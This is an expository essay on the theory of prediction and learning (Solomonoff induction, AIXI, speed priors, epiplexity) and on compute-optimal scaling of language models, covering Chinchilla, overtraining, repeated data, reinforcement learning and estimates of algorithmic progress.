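The weight of a string x is the probability that a computer's output starts with x if you feed it random bits as its program. To predict the next bit after x, the method compares the weight of x followed by 0 with the weight of x followed by 1. Suppose the data are 20 alternating bits and only two programs fit them, a 30-bit program that continues the alternation and a 50-bit program that switches to all zeros. The shorter program has 2^20 times the weight of the longer one, so the method favours it by about a million to one.

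If the data follow a fixed program, the method makes few errors. The total weight of all programs starts at no more than 1. Whenever the method predicts the wrong bit, programs with at least half of the remaining weight also predicted that bit, so the data rule them out and the remaining weight falls by at least half. The true program is never ruled out, so if it is 1,000 bits long, the total can never fall below that program's weight, 2^-1000. The method therefore makes at most 1,000 errors, however long the sequence continues.

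Most real data are partly random, so the best one can do is to predict the correct probabilities. Let μ be the true source, which gives the probability of each next bit, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that calculates these probabilities. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, states Solomonoff's main result, which holds up to a constant that doesn't depend on μ:

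expected sum of (predicted probability - true probability)² ≤ ½ ln 2 × K(μ)

The sum covers every prediction the method will ever make, and for a 1,000-bit source it is at most about 347. The average squared error over the first million predictions is then at most 0.00035, which corresponds to a typical error in the probability of about 0.02. Out of infinitely many predictions, at most about 35,000 are expected to be off by more than 0.1.

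Hutter also proved a limit on how many more wrong guesses Solomonoff's method makes than a predictor that knows the true source. Suppose the source is 1,000 bits long, and the predictor that knows it still guesses wrong 10% of the time because of randomness. Over a million bits, that predictor makes about 100,000 errors, and Solomonoff's method makes at most about 18,000 more. Over a billion bits, the excess is at most about 528,000, or 0.05% of the predictions. No other predictor can do significantly better without knowing the source. Hutter concluded that, computation aside, sequence prediction had been "solved in a universal way".

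The guarantee weakens as the source becomes more complex. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) estimate that frontier AI models contain terabytes of information. If the source of some data took one terabyte to describe, or 8e12 bits, the bound on the sum of squared errors would be about 2.8e12. The bound would be uninformative until the learner had made trillions of predictions.

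### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language, which in this theory means the reference machine that runs it. Any such machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant, and the bound on the number of errors also changes by at most a constant.

When there is little data, that constant can determine the prediction. Suppose the data are 20 zeros. On one machine, a program that prints zeros forever takes 10 bits, and one that prints 20 zeros followed by ones takes 30, so the method favours another zero by a million to 1. Someone could design a machine on which the first program takes 40 bits and the second takes 5. With the same data, the method then favours a one by more than 30 billion to 1. If the next bit is a zero, the method has made an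 error, but the second program is ruled out and no longer affects its predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the method isn't guaranteed to get even one of the first m bits right.

Nobody has found a convincing definition of a natural reference machine, so we can't yet settle this by choosing one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers allowing only machines that need a short interpreter on some standard machine, but objects that somebody still has to choose the standard machine. Solomonoff induction is therefore a family of predictors whose predictions agree in the long run but can differ completely at the start.

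### Why no computer can run it

The sum that defines M(x) includes programs that run for a very long time before printing anything. No general method can determine whether such a program will eventually print the next bit or run forever, which is Turing's halting problem. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but it can never compute how close it is.

More generally, any predictor that a computer can run fails on some computable sequence. A program can run the predictor at each step and then print the opposite of the predicted bit, so that every prediction is wrong. The program consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence it prints is computable, and Solomonoff's method would make only a limited number of errors on it. His method therefore can't be computable.

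*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* extends this argument by showing that the opposing sequence is barely more complex than the predictor it defeats. The paper concludes that a computable predictor that eventually succeeds on every sequence up to some high level of complexity must be about that complex itself, even with unlimited time and data. A simple predictor can succeed on some sequences far more complex than itself, but not on all of them.

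One practical alternative is to combine a limited list of predictors. Schmidhuber gives the example of 1,000 commercial programs for predicting the stock market. If one of them gives the true probabilities and all start with equal weight, the sum of squared errors is at most ½ ln 1,000, or about 3.5, so it takes very little data to find out which one to trust. However, the computer has to run all 1,000 programs.

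This illustrates why learning can need little data but a lot of computation. The computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates, while the number of errors grows only with its logarithm. Going from 1,000 candidates to 2^1000 raises the limit on the squared error from 3.5 to 347 but multiplies the computation by about 10^298.

### Learning to act

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. At each step, Hutter's agent, AIXI, takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program for the environment that is consistent with the history so far, weights each by 2^-(program length), and takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some time horizon. Hutter argued that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible and expected someone to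 prove it universally optimal.

The guarantees for prediction do not carry over to agents, because a predictor sees the correct answer after every mistake, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter exploited this with a "dogmatic" choice of weights, which gives a high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. AIXI then sticks to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from it, so it never gets evidence that the punishment isn't real. A bad choice of reference machine can therefore permanently keep an agent from doing well, while it causes a predictor to make only a limited number of errors.

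The one form of optimality proven for AIXI was that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that in the class of all computable environments, every policy has this property, even bad ones. They concluded that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of reference machine.

More exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a possible environment at random, according to the probabilities it currently assigns, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. But exploration can be harmful when mistakes can't be undone. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out, and then has no chance to learn about recharging. He concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities to survive.

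AIXI is also impossible to compute, so Hutter designed AIXItl, a version with limits on time and program length. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps for each decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will get. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their reward. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Measured by these estimates, it does at least as well as any single program it kept.

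AIXItl takes about 2^l × t steps for each decision. With l = 100, which allows programs of about 12 bytes, and t equal to one microsecond, one decision takes about 1e24 seconds, about three million times the age of the universe. Checking the proofs takes a further l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps at the start, where l_P is the maximum proof length in bits. Proofs are usually much longer than the programs they are about, so Hutter expected this initial check to take far longer than the decisions. AIXItl therefore has the same problem with huge constants as Levin search and Hutter's algorithm. It can also miss a program that chooses good actions but can't prove how good they are.

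### Penalising slow programs

Solomonoff's method gives a program the same weight whether it finishes in a second or a billion years. Schmidhuber proposed a different weighting, the Speed Prior, for data produced by a machine with limited resources. He assumed that data are less likely the longer they take to compute, so that all data requiring more than t steps have a total probability of at most a constant divided by t.

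Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) analysed this proposal and a simpler variant in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. The variant weights each program by 2^-length divided by its running time, so it trades length against running time at the same rate as Levin complexity.

Their guarantees apply to sources that a program can calculate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. If such a source is not random, the variant's number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the length of the sequence. For random sources, its excess errors in n predictions grow no faster than √(n log n), so the average excess per prediction shrinks towards zero. Schmidhuber's original version has the same logarithmic guarantee for non-random sources, but nobody has proved a useful guarantee for it on random ones.

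Unlike Solomonoff's method, both versions are computable, but they are extremely slow. Filan and colleagues give an algorithm for the original whose running time grows exponentially with the length of the data, and one for the variant whose running time grows as an exponential of an exponential. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the predictions of either version, even approximately. If one existed, the sequence that always contradicts its predictions could also be computed in polynomial time. The method would then have to make few errors on that sequence, which contradicts the fact that it gets every prediction wrong.

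The original version can make its predictions in polynomial time on sequences that are easy to compute. However, the step count in the proof includes a factor of 2^(2l), where l is the length in bits of the program that generates the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program, this factor is about 10^602.

### Patterns that no efficient learner can find

These algorithms are slow because they try so many programs. A cleverer method might find the right one sooner, but cryptography gives strong reasons to think that in some cases no such method exists.

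Anyone who has a pseudorandom function's secret key can quickly calculate its output for any input. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the outputs from those of a rule drawn at random. Encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key produces such outputs, and Finzi and colleagues note that JAX, a machine-learning library, generates its random numbers this way.

Suppose the key has 256 bits, the encryption program takes 10,000 bits, and a learner has to predict the first bit of each encrypted number. Solomonoff's method would make at most about 10,256 errors in total. Far fewer examples are enough to identify the key. Each one rules out about half of the wrong keys, so after 300 examples the expected number of wrong keys that still fit is 2^-44, or practically zero. But finding the key by trying them all could take up to 1.2e77 tests. Even if each test took one operation,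 the 5e26 operations of the largest known training run would cover only about 4e-51 of the keys.

Suppose an efficient learner could predict a pseudorandom function's outputs for new inputs noticeably more than half the time. You could then test whether a set of outputs came from that function or from a random rule by training the learner on some of them and checking its predictions on the rest. With a random rule, the learner would average 50%, by the no-free-lunch theorem, so a clearly higher score would indicate the pseudorandom function. But by definition, no efficient test can distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random rule, so no such learner exists. This argument applies to every learning method, including neural networks and methods not yet invented. More examples don't help unless there are so many that reading them is infeasible.

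All this assumes that pseudorandom functions exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, and much of modern cryptography depends on them, but nobody has proved that they do. A proof would also settle one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by showing that P is not equal to NP.

Hutter discusses a similar case, the RSA encryption system. Someone without the private key can find the prime factors of the public key and use them to decrypt a message. This rule has a short description, so AIXI would need very little experience to learn it, even though finding the factors could take an impossibly long time. Hutter considered this separation of data from computing time one of the key insights behind his theory. It makes the mathematics much simpler, but a theory of learning that leaves out computing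 time can't distinguish patterns a real machine could find from those it couldn't.

The argument shows that a short description and plenty of data are not enough to make something learnable. It doesn't show that language models are missing many hidden regularities in text, because designers of encryption systems deliberately make patterns hard to find, and we have no particular reason to expect most natural data to be like this.

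### What a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of how much structure in data is available to an observer with limited computation. They consider only models that can calculate their probabilities within a time limit T. Among these, they choose the one with the smallest total of

length of the model + expected length of the data when encoded with the model

The first term is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure an observer can extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. Suppose a 1,000-bit model compresses a dataset to 700,000 bits and a 50,000-bit model compresses it to 600,000. The longer model has the lower total, 650,000 bits. If no other model within the time limit does better, the data have 50,000 bits of structure and 600,000 bits of apparent randomness.

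For pseudorandom data, this measure gives very different results from the older ones. If a generator turns a random 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has only 256 bits of Shannon entropy, the usual measure of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, such output has nearly maximum randomness and almost no structure. The proof concerns what happens as seeds get longer, so it gives no exact figure for a 256-bit seed.

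A time limit can also increase the amount there is to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine how a grid of cells changes at each step. An observer with unlimited computation needs only these rules, because it can simulate every step. An observer with less time may do better by also learning about the larger shapes that emerge, such as "gliders", which travel across the grid. Its best model can therefore be longer than the program that generated the data. Similarly, AlphaZero learned chess and other games by playing against itself, and its trained network is much larger than a description of the rules of chess.

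The formal definition limits the time needed to use a model, not the time needed to find it. If a dataset comes from one fixed secret key, the best model includes the key, which then counts as structure even though no efficient learner could discover it. The result for pseudorandom data avoids this problem by averaging over all possible seeds. In experiments, Finzi and colleagues describe a network by the training process that produced it, so the computation used in training does count. Their simplest estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. It rests on a heuristic argument, but it usually ranks datasets in much the same order as a more rigorous method.

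The theory is still incomplete. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, some data sources have structure that grows at least logarithmically with the size of the data. They acknowledge that this lower bound is far below the growth they see in some natural data. A dataset with a lot of structure also may not be useful for a particular task.

### The best learner for a given budget

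No learner can be the best at everything within its own computing budget. The sequence that always contradicts its predictions takes only slightly more computation than the learner itself, and a second learner with a slightly larger budget can predict that sequence perfectly by running the first and reversing its answers. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 result by Vladimir Vovk that fits this pattern. Given a polynomial limit on the time a source may take and a limit on how much information it uses, some polynomial-time predictor succeeds on every source within those limits, but it can fail on sources that take longer.

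A best learner exists if you specify which problems matter, how likely each one is, and how much time and memory the learner may use. Only a finite number of programs fit within a fixed length, so at least one of them must have the lowest expected error. But finding it this way is impractical, because there may be up to 2^l programs to compare if the length is l bits. For language models, nobody can write down the probabilities of the problems either, because they depend on everything people might write or ask. Schmidhuber regards the ideal predictors as a standard for judging practical ones, but for ordinary text nobody can calculate what the ideal predictor would score. Developers therefore have to look for better learners by comparing the methods they know on the data and tasks they have.

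## What is the best way to spend a fixed training budget?

Once a developer has chosen a training method, finding the best use of computation is a much smaller problem that experiments can largely solve. For a transformer that learns from text, the main decision is how to divide a fixed number of FLOP between a larger model and more training data. This division has a clear optimum, although estimates of it have changed several times. The best split also depends on whether the developer wants the lowest loss or something else.

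### Why an optimum exists

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND FLOP. If C is fixed, doubling the size of the model halves the number of tokens it can learn from. The loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a very small model can't capture much of the structure of language however long it trains, and a very large one uses up the budget before it has learned much.

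Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, located it by experiment. They chose nine budgets between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, adjusting the number of tokens so that every run in a group used the same compute. In each group, the final loss fell as the models got larger, reached a minimum and then rose again. They described their results with the formula

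L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss L is the average of -ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The size term, A/N^α, is the loss due to having too few parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the loss due to having too few tokens. The reducible loss is the sum of these two terms. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later corrected the fit to

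L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

To find the optimum, imagine raising N by 1% and cutting D by 1% to stay within the budget. The size term falls by about α percent of its value, and the data term rises by about β percent of its value. At the best model size these changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

As N increases within a fixed budget, the left side falls and the right side rises, so they are equal at exactly one size. Substituting D = C/6N gives

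N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). With the corrected fit, the best N grows as C^0.51 and the best D as C^0.49. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use slightly more than three times as many parameters and three times as many tokens.

The formula summarises experiments and doesn't come from a deeper theory, so this optimum applies only to the kind of model and data in those experiments.

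### A worked budget

DeepMind's language model Gopher took about 5.76e23 FLOP to train. A common rule of thumb is that a compute-optimal run uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens takes about 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, so the best model for Gopher's budget has about 69 billion parameters and is trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gets almost the same answer from a fit to a different dataset: 70.0 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens.

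Hoffmann and his colleagues tested their prediction by training Chinchilla, a model close to the optimum. Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and was trained on far less data. The table compares the two models, with losses calculated from the corrected fit.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
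| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Size term | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Data term | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Reducible loss | 0.1824 | 0.1567 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss a little, but the extra data lowers it much more, so its reducible loss is 14% lower than Gopher's. By the same formula, a run with the best split between model size and data would match Gopher's loss with less than half of Gopher's training budget.

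Smaller mistakes in model size raise the loss much less, because the loss changes slowly near the minimum. At this budget, a model half or twice the best size has about 3% more reducible loss, which is equivalent to wasting about 16% of the compute.

### How the estimate changed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made the first influential estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, mostly with the same batch size and schedule for adjusting the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. They concluded that as compute C increases, the best number of parameters N grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens D only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much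 data. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter.

Kaplan and his colleagues noticed that their results could not hold indefinitely. Data would grow so slowly that two of their equations would contradict each other at a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the exponent for N in three ways. Taking the lowest loss that any model size reached at each level of compute gave 0.50, and finding the minimum loss for each of the nine fixed budgets gave 0.49. Fitting the formula for L to all the final losses gave 0.46. All three estimates implied that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

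The suspected cause of the disagreement was the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, but the earlier study used such a long schedule that its shorter runs ended before the rate had fallen much. This does raise the loss of those runs, but later experiments showed that it has little effect on the best split between model size and training data.

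Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then changed the set-up one step at a time. Their estimates of the exponent for N on one of two datasets were:

| Set-up, with each change added to the ones above unless noted | Exponent for N |
|---|---|
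| Close to that of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 |
| Including the computation in the output layer | 0.706 |
| A shorter warm-up for smaller models | 0.602 |
| A learning-rate schedule to match each run | 0.571 |
| Batch size and optimiser settings to suit each model, without the matched schedule | 0.497 |

The output layer converts the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the computation by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest, which distorts the trend. The warm-up is the initial period when the learning rate gradually rises. In the older set-up it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than an entire ideal run for some small models. These models needed extra data to finish the warm-up, so the best amount of data appeared to grow more slowly with compute than it really does. The starting figure of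 0.835 is higher than the 0.73 reported by Kaplan and his colleagues because they had already adjusted their result for batch size. Without that adjustment, their figure was 0.88.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to how the earlier study counted parameters. That study left out the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate a study that left these out and used models as small as the earlier study's, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters included and 0.74 without the embeddings. The largest had only 4.6 million parameters, so Porian and his colleagues' experiments are better evidence about the other causes.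 Both studies support an exponent close to 0.5 and find that the learning-rate schedule matters little.

The Chinchilla study also contained a mistake. Its published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the study's other two methods gave about 20, and Chinchilla itself was trained at about that ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, left out five outliers and fitted the formula again, which gave about 20. The original fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula less accurate. The original confidence interval for the exponent relating optimal model size to compute, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow, since that precision would have required about 600,000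 training runs.

The corrected result has held up fairly well. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), different ways of counting the parameters in Hoffmann's models give numbers that differ by up to 15.2%, but this makes no meaningful difference to the best ratio of tokens to parameters. The ratio does depend on the data. Besiroglu and his colleagues mention a 2024 study in which better data lowered it.

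Developers can still misjudge the optimum when they apply the method to their own models. Many fit a parabola to the losses at each budget and take its lowest point. If α and β differ, the true curve is lopsided, so the parabola's minimum differs from the true one, and a poor choice of model sizes makes the error worse. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this error using published data for Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta. At 3.8e25 FLOP, the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, the parabolas overestimate the best number of tokens by about 60%. Because loss changes little near the optimum, the mistake wastes only about 6.5% of the budget.

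This matters more for predictions about data. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 online essay, takes the Llama 3 report's figure of 40 tokens per parameter as the optimum for that budget and suggests that the ratio may keep rising. But if the token count was 60% too high, the model was also too small for the same budget, so the ratio was about 2.6 times too high. The corrected ratio would be roughly 16 tokens per parameter, which leaves little evidence of a rise.

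### Models with many users

A model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP to generate a token, so a smaller model saves computation every time someone uses it. A developer can make up for the smaller size by overtraining, which means training on more data than the compute-optimal amount.

According to the corrected fit, the optimal model for Gopher's budget has about 72 billion parameters and is trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. A model half that size could reach the same loss with 3.3 trillion tokens, or about 93 per parameter. Training it would take 26% more compute, an extra 1.5e23 FLOP, but each generated token would take 7.2e10 FLOP less. The smaller model would therefore use less compute overall after generating about 2 trillion tokens.

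Extra training data can make up for a smaller model only up to a point. To reach the same loss, a model a quarter of the optimal size would need 18 times as many tokens and 4.5 times as much training compute, and a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never reach it, even with unlimited data. These figures may be too optimistic for very long runs. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that models kept improving at extreme training lengths, but more slowly than the fitted formula predicted.

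Overtraining is now standard practice for smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to get models that are cheap to run. The largest models in a family often remain close to compute-optimal, according to Czech and colleagues.

### Repeated data and sparse models

The formula assumes that every token is new. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 5e26 FLOP, the size of the largest known run, would train about 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. *Slowdown After 2028* gives training set sizes of 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, both released in 2025. A run with this budget could therefore already use up a dataset of that size in a single pass.

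Developers can train on the same data several times, but each repetition teaches the model less than new data would. The essay cites experiments from 2023 in which going through the data about five times was nearly as good as having five times as much data. More passes helped somewhat, up to about 15.

The experiments on repeated data used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. A reader commenting on the essay objects that much larger datasets probably contain the same facts many times in different words, so repeating them may lose its value sooner. But repeating good data can be better than adding poor data. In one test the essayist cites, researchers kept the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia and trained on it twice, which gave better results than training once on the whole dataset.

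*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) accounts for repeated data by counting the number of different tokens separately from the total number the model processes. It fits a formula with both quantities to five published sets of training runs, but each set covers only some of the possible combinations, and the Chinchilla runs repeat no data. The value of repeating trillions of tokens is therefore still uncertain.

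Sparse models, also called mixtures of experts, make the shortage of data worse. They consist of many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. A sparse model can reach a lower loss with the same training compute, but it needs more data to do so. The essay reports results from January 2025 in which a model that used one in eight of its parameters for each token needed about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model. With one in 32 active, it needed about six times as many.

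If six times as many tokens means 120 per active parameter, the best use of 5e26 FLOP is to train a model with about 830 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens. That would take two and a half passes through a 40-trillion-token dataset, which should reduce performance only slightly if the 2023 results carry over. With ten times the budget, the model would need about 320 trillion tokens, or eight passes, and by then repeated data is noticeably less useful than new data.

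### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Training now begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. This works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Models trained this way often write out many reasoning steps before they answer. At 2N FLOP per token, a response of 10,000 tokens takes 100 times as much computation as one of 100 tokens, apart from the extra computation needed to handle a long text.

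Another way to use more computation on a problem is to let the model try it several times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

Suppose a large model solves a problem 50% of the time, and a model a fifth of the size solves it 30% of the time. The smaller model can make five attempts with the same computation, which gives it an 83% chance of solving the problem at least once. But if 30% is an average over many problems, and the model always solves some of them and never solves the rest, repeated attempts don't help. The benefit therefore depends on how the model's chance of success varies between problems. Someone or something also has to recognise the correct answer among the attempts.

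Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how giving a model several attempts at each question changes the best way to train it, in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They tested 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters on eight fairly simple tasks. They set one limit on computation for training, 6ND, and another on computation for use, 2Nk, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and k is the number of attempts. A smaller model therefore gets more attempts. They predicted performance in two ways, by adding a term for the number of attempts to the Chinchilla formula and by modelling how the chance of success varies between questions.

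They allowed 140 billion FLOP per token when the model is used for their main forecast. This is enough for one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters, ten by one with 7 billion or a hundred by one with 700 million. Both methods favoured much smaller models than the usual rule, trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Small models that Roberts and his colleagues trained in this way consistently did better than compute-optimal ones given the same computation during use. The advantage remained after further training on example answers, although overtrained models were harder to improve at that stage.

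This is direct evidence that the best training split depends on how people will use the model. But the forecasts are extrapolated to 1e25 FLOP from models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the experiments tested separate attempts, not one long chain of reasoning. Success meant that at least one attempt was right, so the results apply most directly to tasks whose answers can be checked reliably.

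Reinforcement learning can reduce the number of attempts a model needs to solve a problem. If it raises the chance of success from 5% to 50%, the original model would need about 14 attempts to match one attempt by the new model. The extra training saves computation every time someone poses such a problem, and removes the need to pick out the right answer from several attempts.

It is less clear how far reinforcement learning extends what a model can do. *Slowdown After 2028* describes experiments in which models with this training did better than their original versions when given only a few attempts, but the original versions overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. Another paper found that 1,000 worked examples of reasoning were enough to bring ordinary models to a similar level. These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly made models more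 reliable at things they could already sometimes do. However, the first set of experiments used only 150 to 450 training steps, and both results were published by early 2025, so they don't show what much larger runs can achieve.

*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article in Transformer, reports that early reinforcement learning gave reasoning models gains comparable to those from more pretraining, at a tiny fraction of the cost. By the time the article appeared, developers had expanded this later stage so much that its cost was approaching that of pretraining. They therefore have to divide their computation between pretraining, reinforcement learning and use, and the formula for N and D covers only pretraining.

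### Diminishing returns

Even with the best split between parameters and tokens, each improvement in pretraining loss takes much more compute than the last. At the optimum, the reducible loss falls as C^(-αβ/(α+β)). If α and β are both 1/3, the exponent is -1/6, so doubling the compute lowers the reducible loss by only 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 64 (2^6) times the compute, with eight times as many parameters and eight times as many tokens. Halving it again takes another factor of 64, for a total of 4,096 times the original compute.

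The measured exponents are close to 1/6, the value at which halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. Pearce and Song give 0.178 for the Chinchilla results, which implies a factor of about 49. The original published fit implies an exponent of 0.155 and a factor of about 88. If training compute grows fivefold each year, as it has since 2020, a 64-fold increase takes about 2.6 years. Better training methods can shorten the time needed to halve the loss.

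A budget 64 times Chinchilla's is 3.7e25 FLOP, about as much as the largest Llama 3 model used. It would halve the reducible loss from 0.157 to 0.078, but the total loss would fall by only 4%, from 1.97 to 1.90, because no model can remove most of it. The corrected fit estimates the irreducible part, E, with a standard error of 0.03, which is a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss and almost two fifths of what would remain after the halving. The remaining room for improvement therefore becomes harder to estimate as models approach the minimum.

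### What a lower loss means for ability

A small difference in total loss can accompany a large difference in ability. According to the corrected formula, Chinchilla's total loss is only 1.3% lower than Gopher's. But the loss is an average per token, so over 1,000 tokens this difference makes a text more than 100 billion times as probable under Chinchilla. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Hoffmann and his colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger training set could have included some test material, though they were less concerned about this for MMLU than for tests of text prediction.

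The improvement was uneven. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, equally well in two and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It was also about as likely to produce toxic text, so predicting text better doesn't necessarily improve a model's behaviour.

Accuracy on a task often follows an S-shaped curve as the loss falls. It stays near the level of guessing, then rises quickly and finally levels off. Roberts and colleagues use such a curve, but they have to fit it to measured results on the tasks themselves. The loss alone doesn't show where on the curve a model is, so halving the reducible loss might greatly improve performance on one task and hardly affect another. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth progress in loss could hide what look like qualitative changes in ability.

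Training after pretraining can also change which of two models is more useful. GPT-4.5 had an unusually large amount of pretraining, but Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

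## How much more efficient can training methods become?

The Chinchilla formula describes how best to use a given amount of compute within one training method. A better method can reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers call this reduction algorithmic progress. The required compute has probably fallen severalfold a year, but much of that progress seems to come from better data and from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run. Nobody knows how much further it can fall. One estimate is a factor of a trillion, and no proof comes close to setting a useful limit.

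### How researchers measure progress

The most direct way to compare old and new methods is to train both again. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they rebuilt 15 popular models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. The figure depends on the performance target. Early models can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, which makes progress look small, but they may never reach a hard one, in which case better methods seem to account for nearly all the improvement. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a later estimate for image recognition, in which efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with an 80% interval from 1.8 to 6.

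Retraining every important language model would cost too much, so most estimates for them rely on published results. In 2024 Anson Ho and others published *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They took the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D with "effective" numbers that grow with the year Y:

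effective N = N × e^(a(Y - Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(b(Y - Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are rates of improvement. After one year, a developer can reach the same loss with e^a times fewer parameters and e^b times fewer tokens, so the compute falls by a factor of e^(a+b). The fitted rates imply that the required compute halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. The total gain over the period was a factor of about 22,000.

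This approach wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the effects of the two are hard to separate in the data. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Ho himself, in Epoch AI's newsletter, called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

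### From 3 to 60 times a year

More recent estimates use test scores instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, for 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share the same training method and data. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

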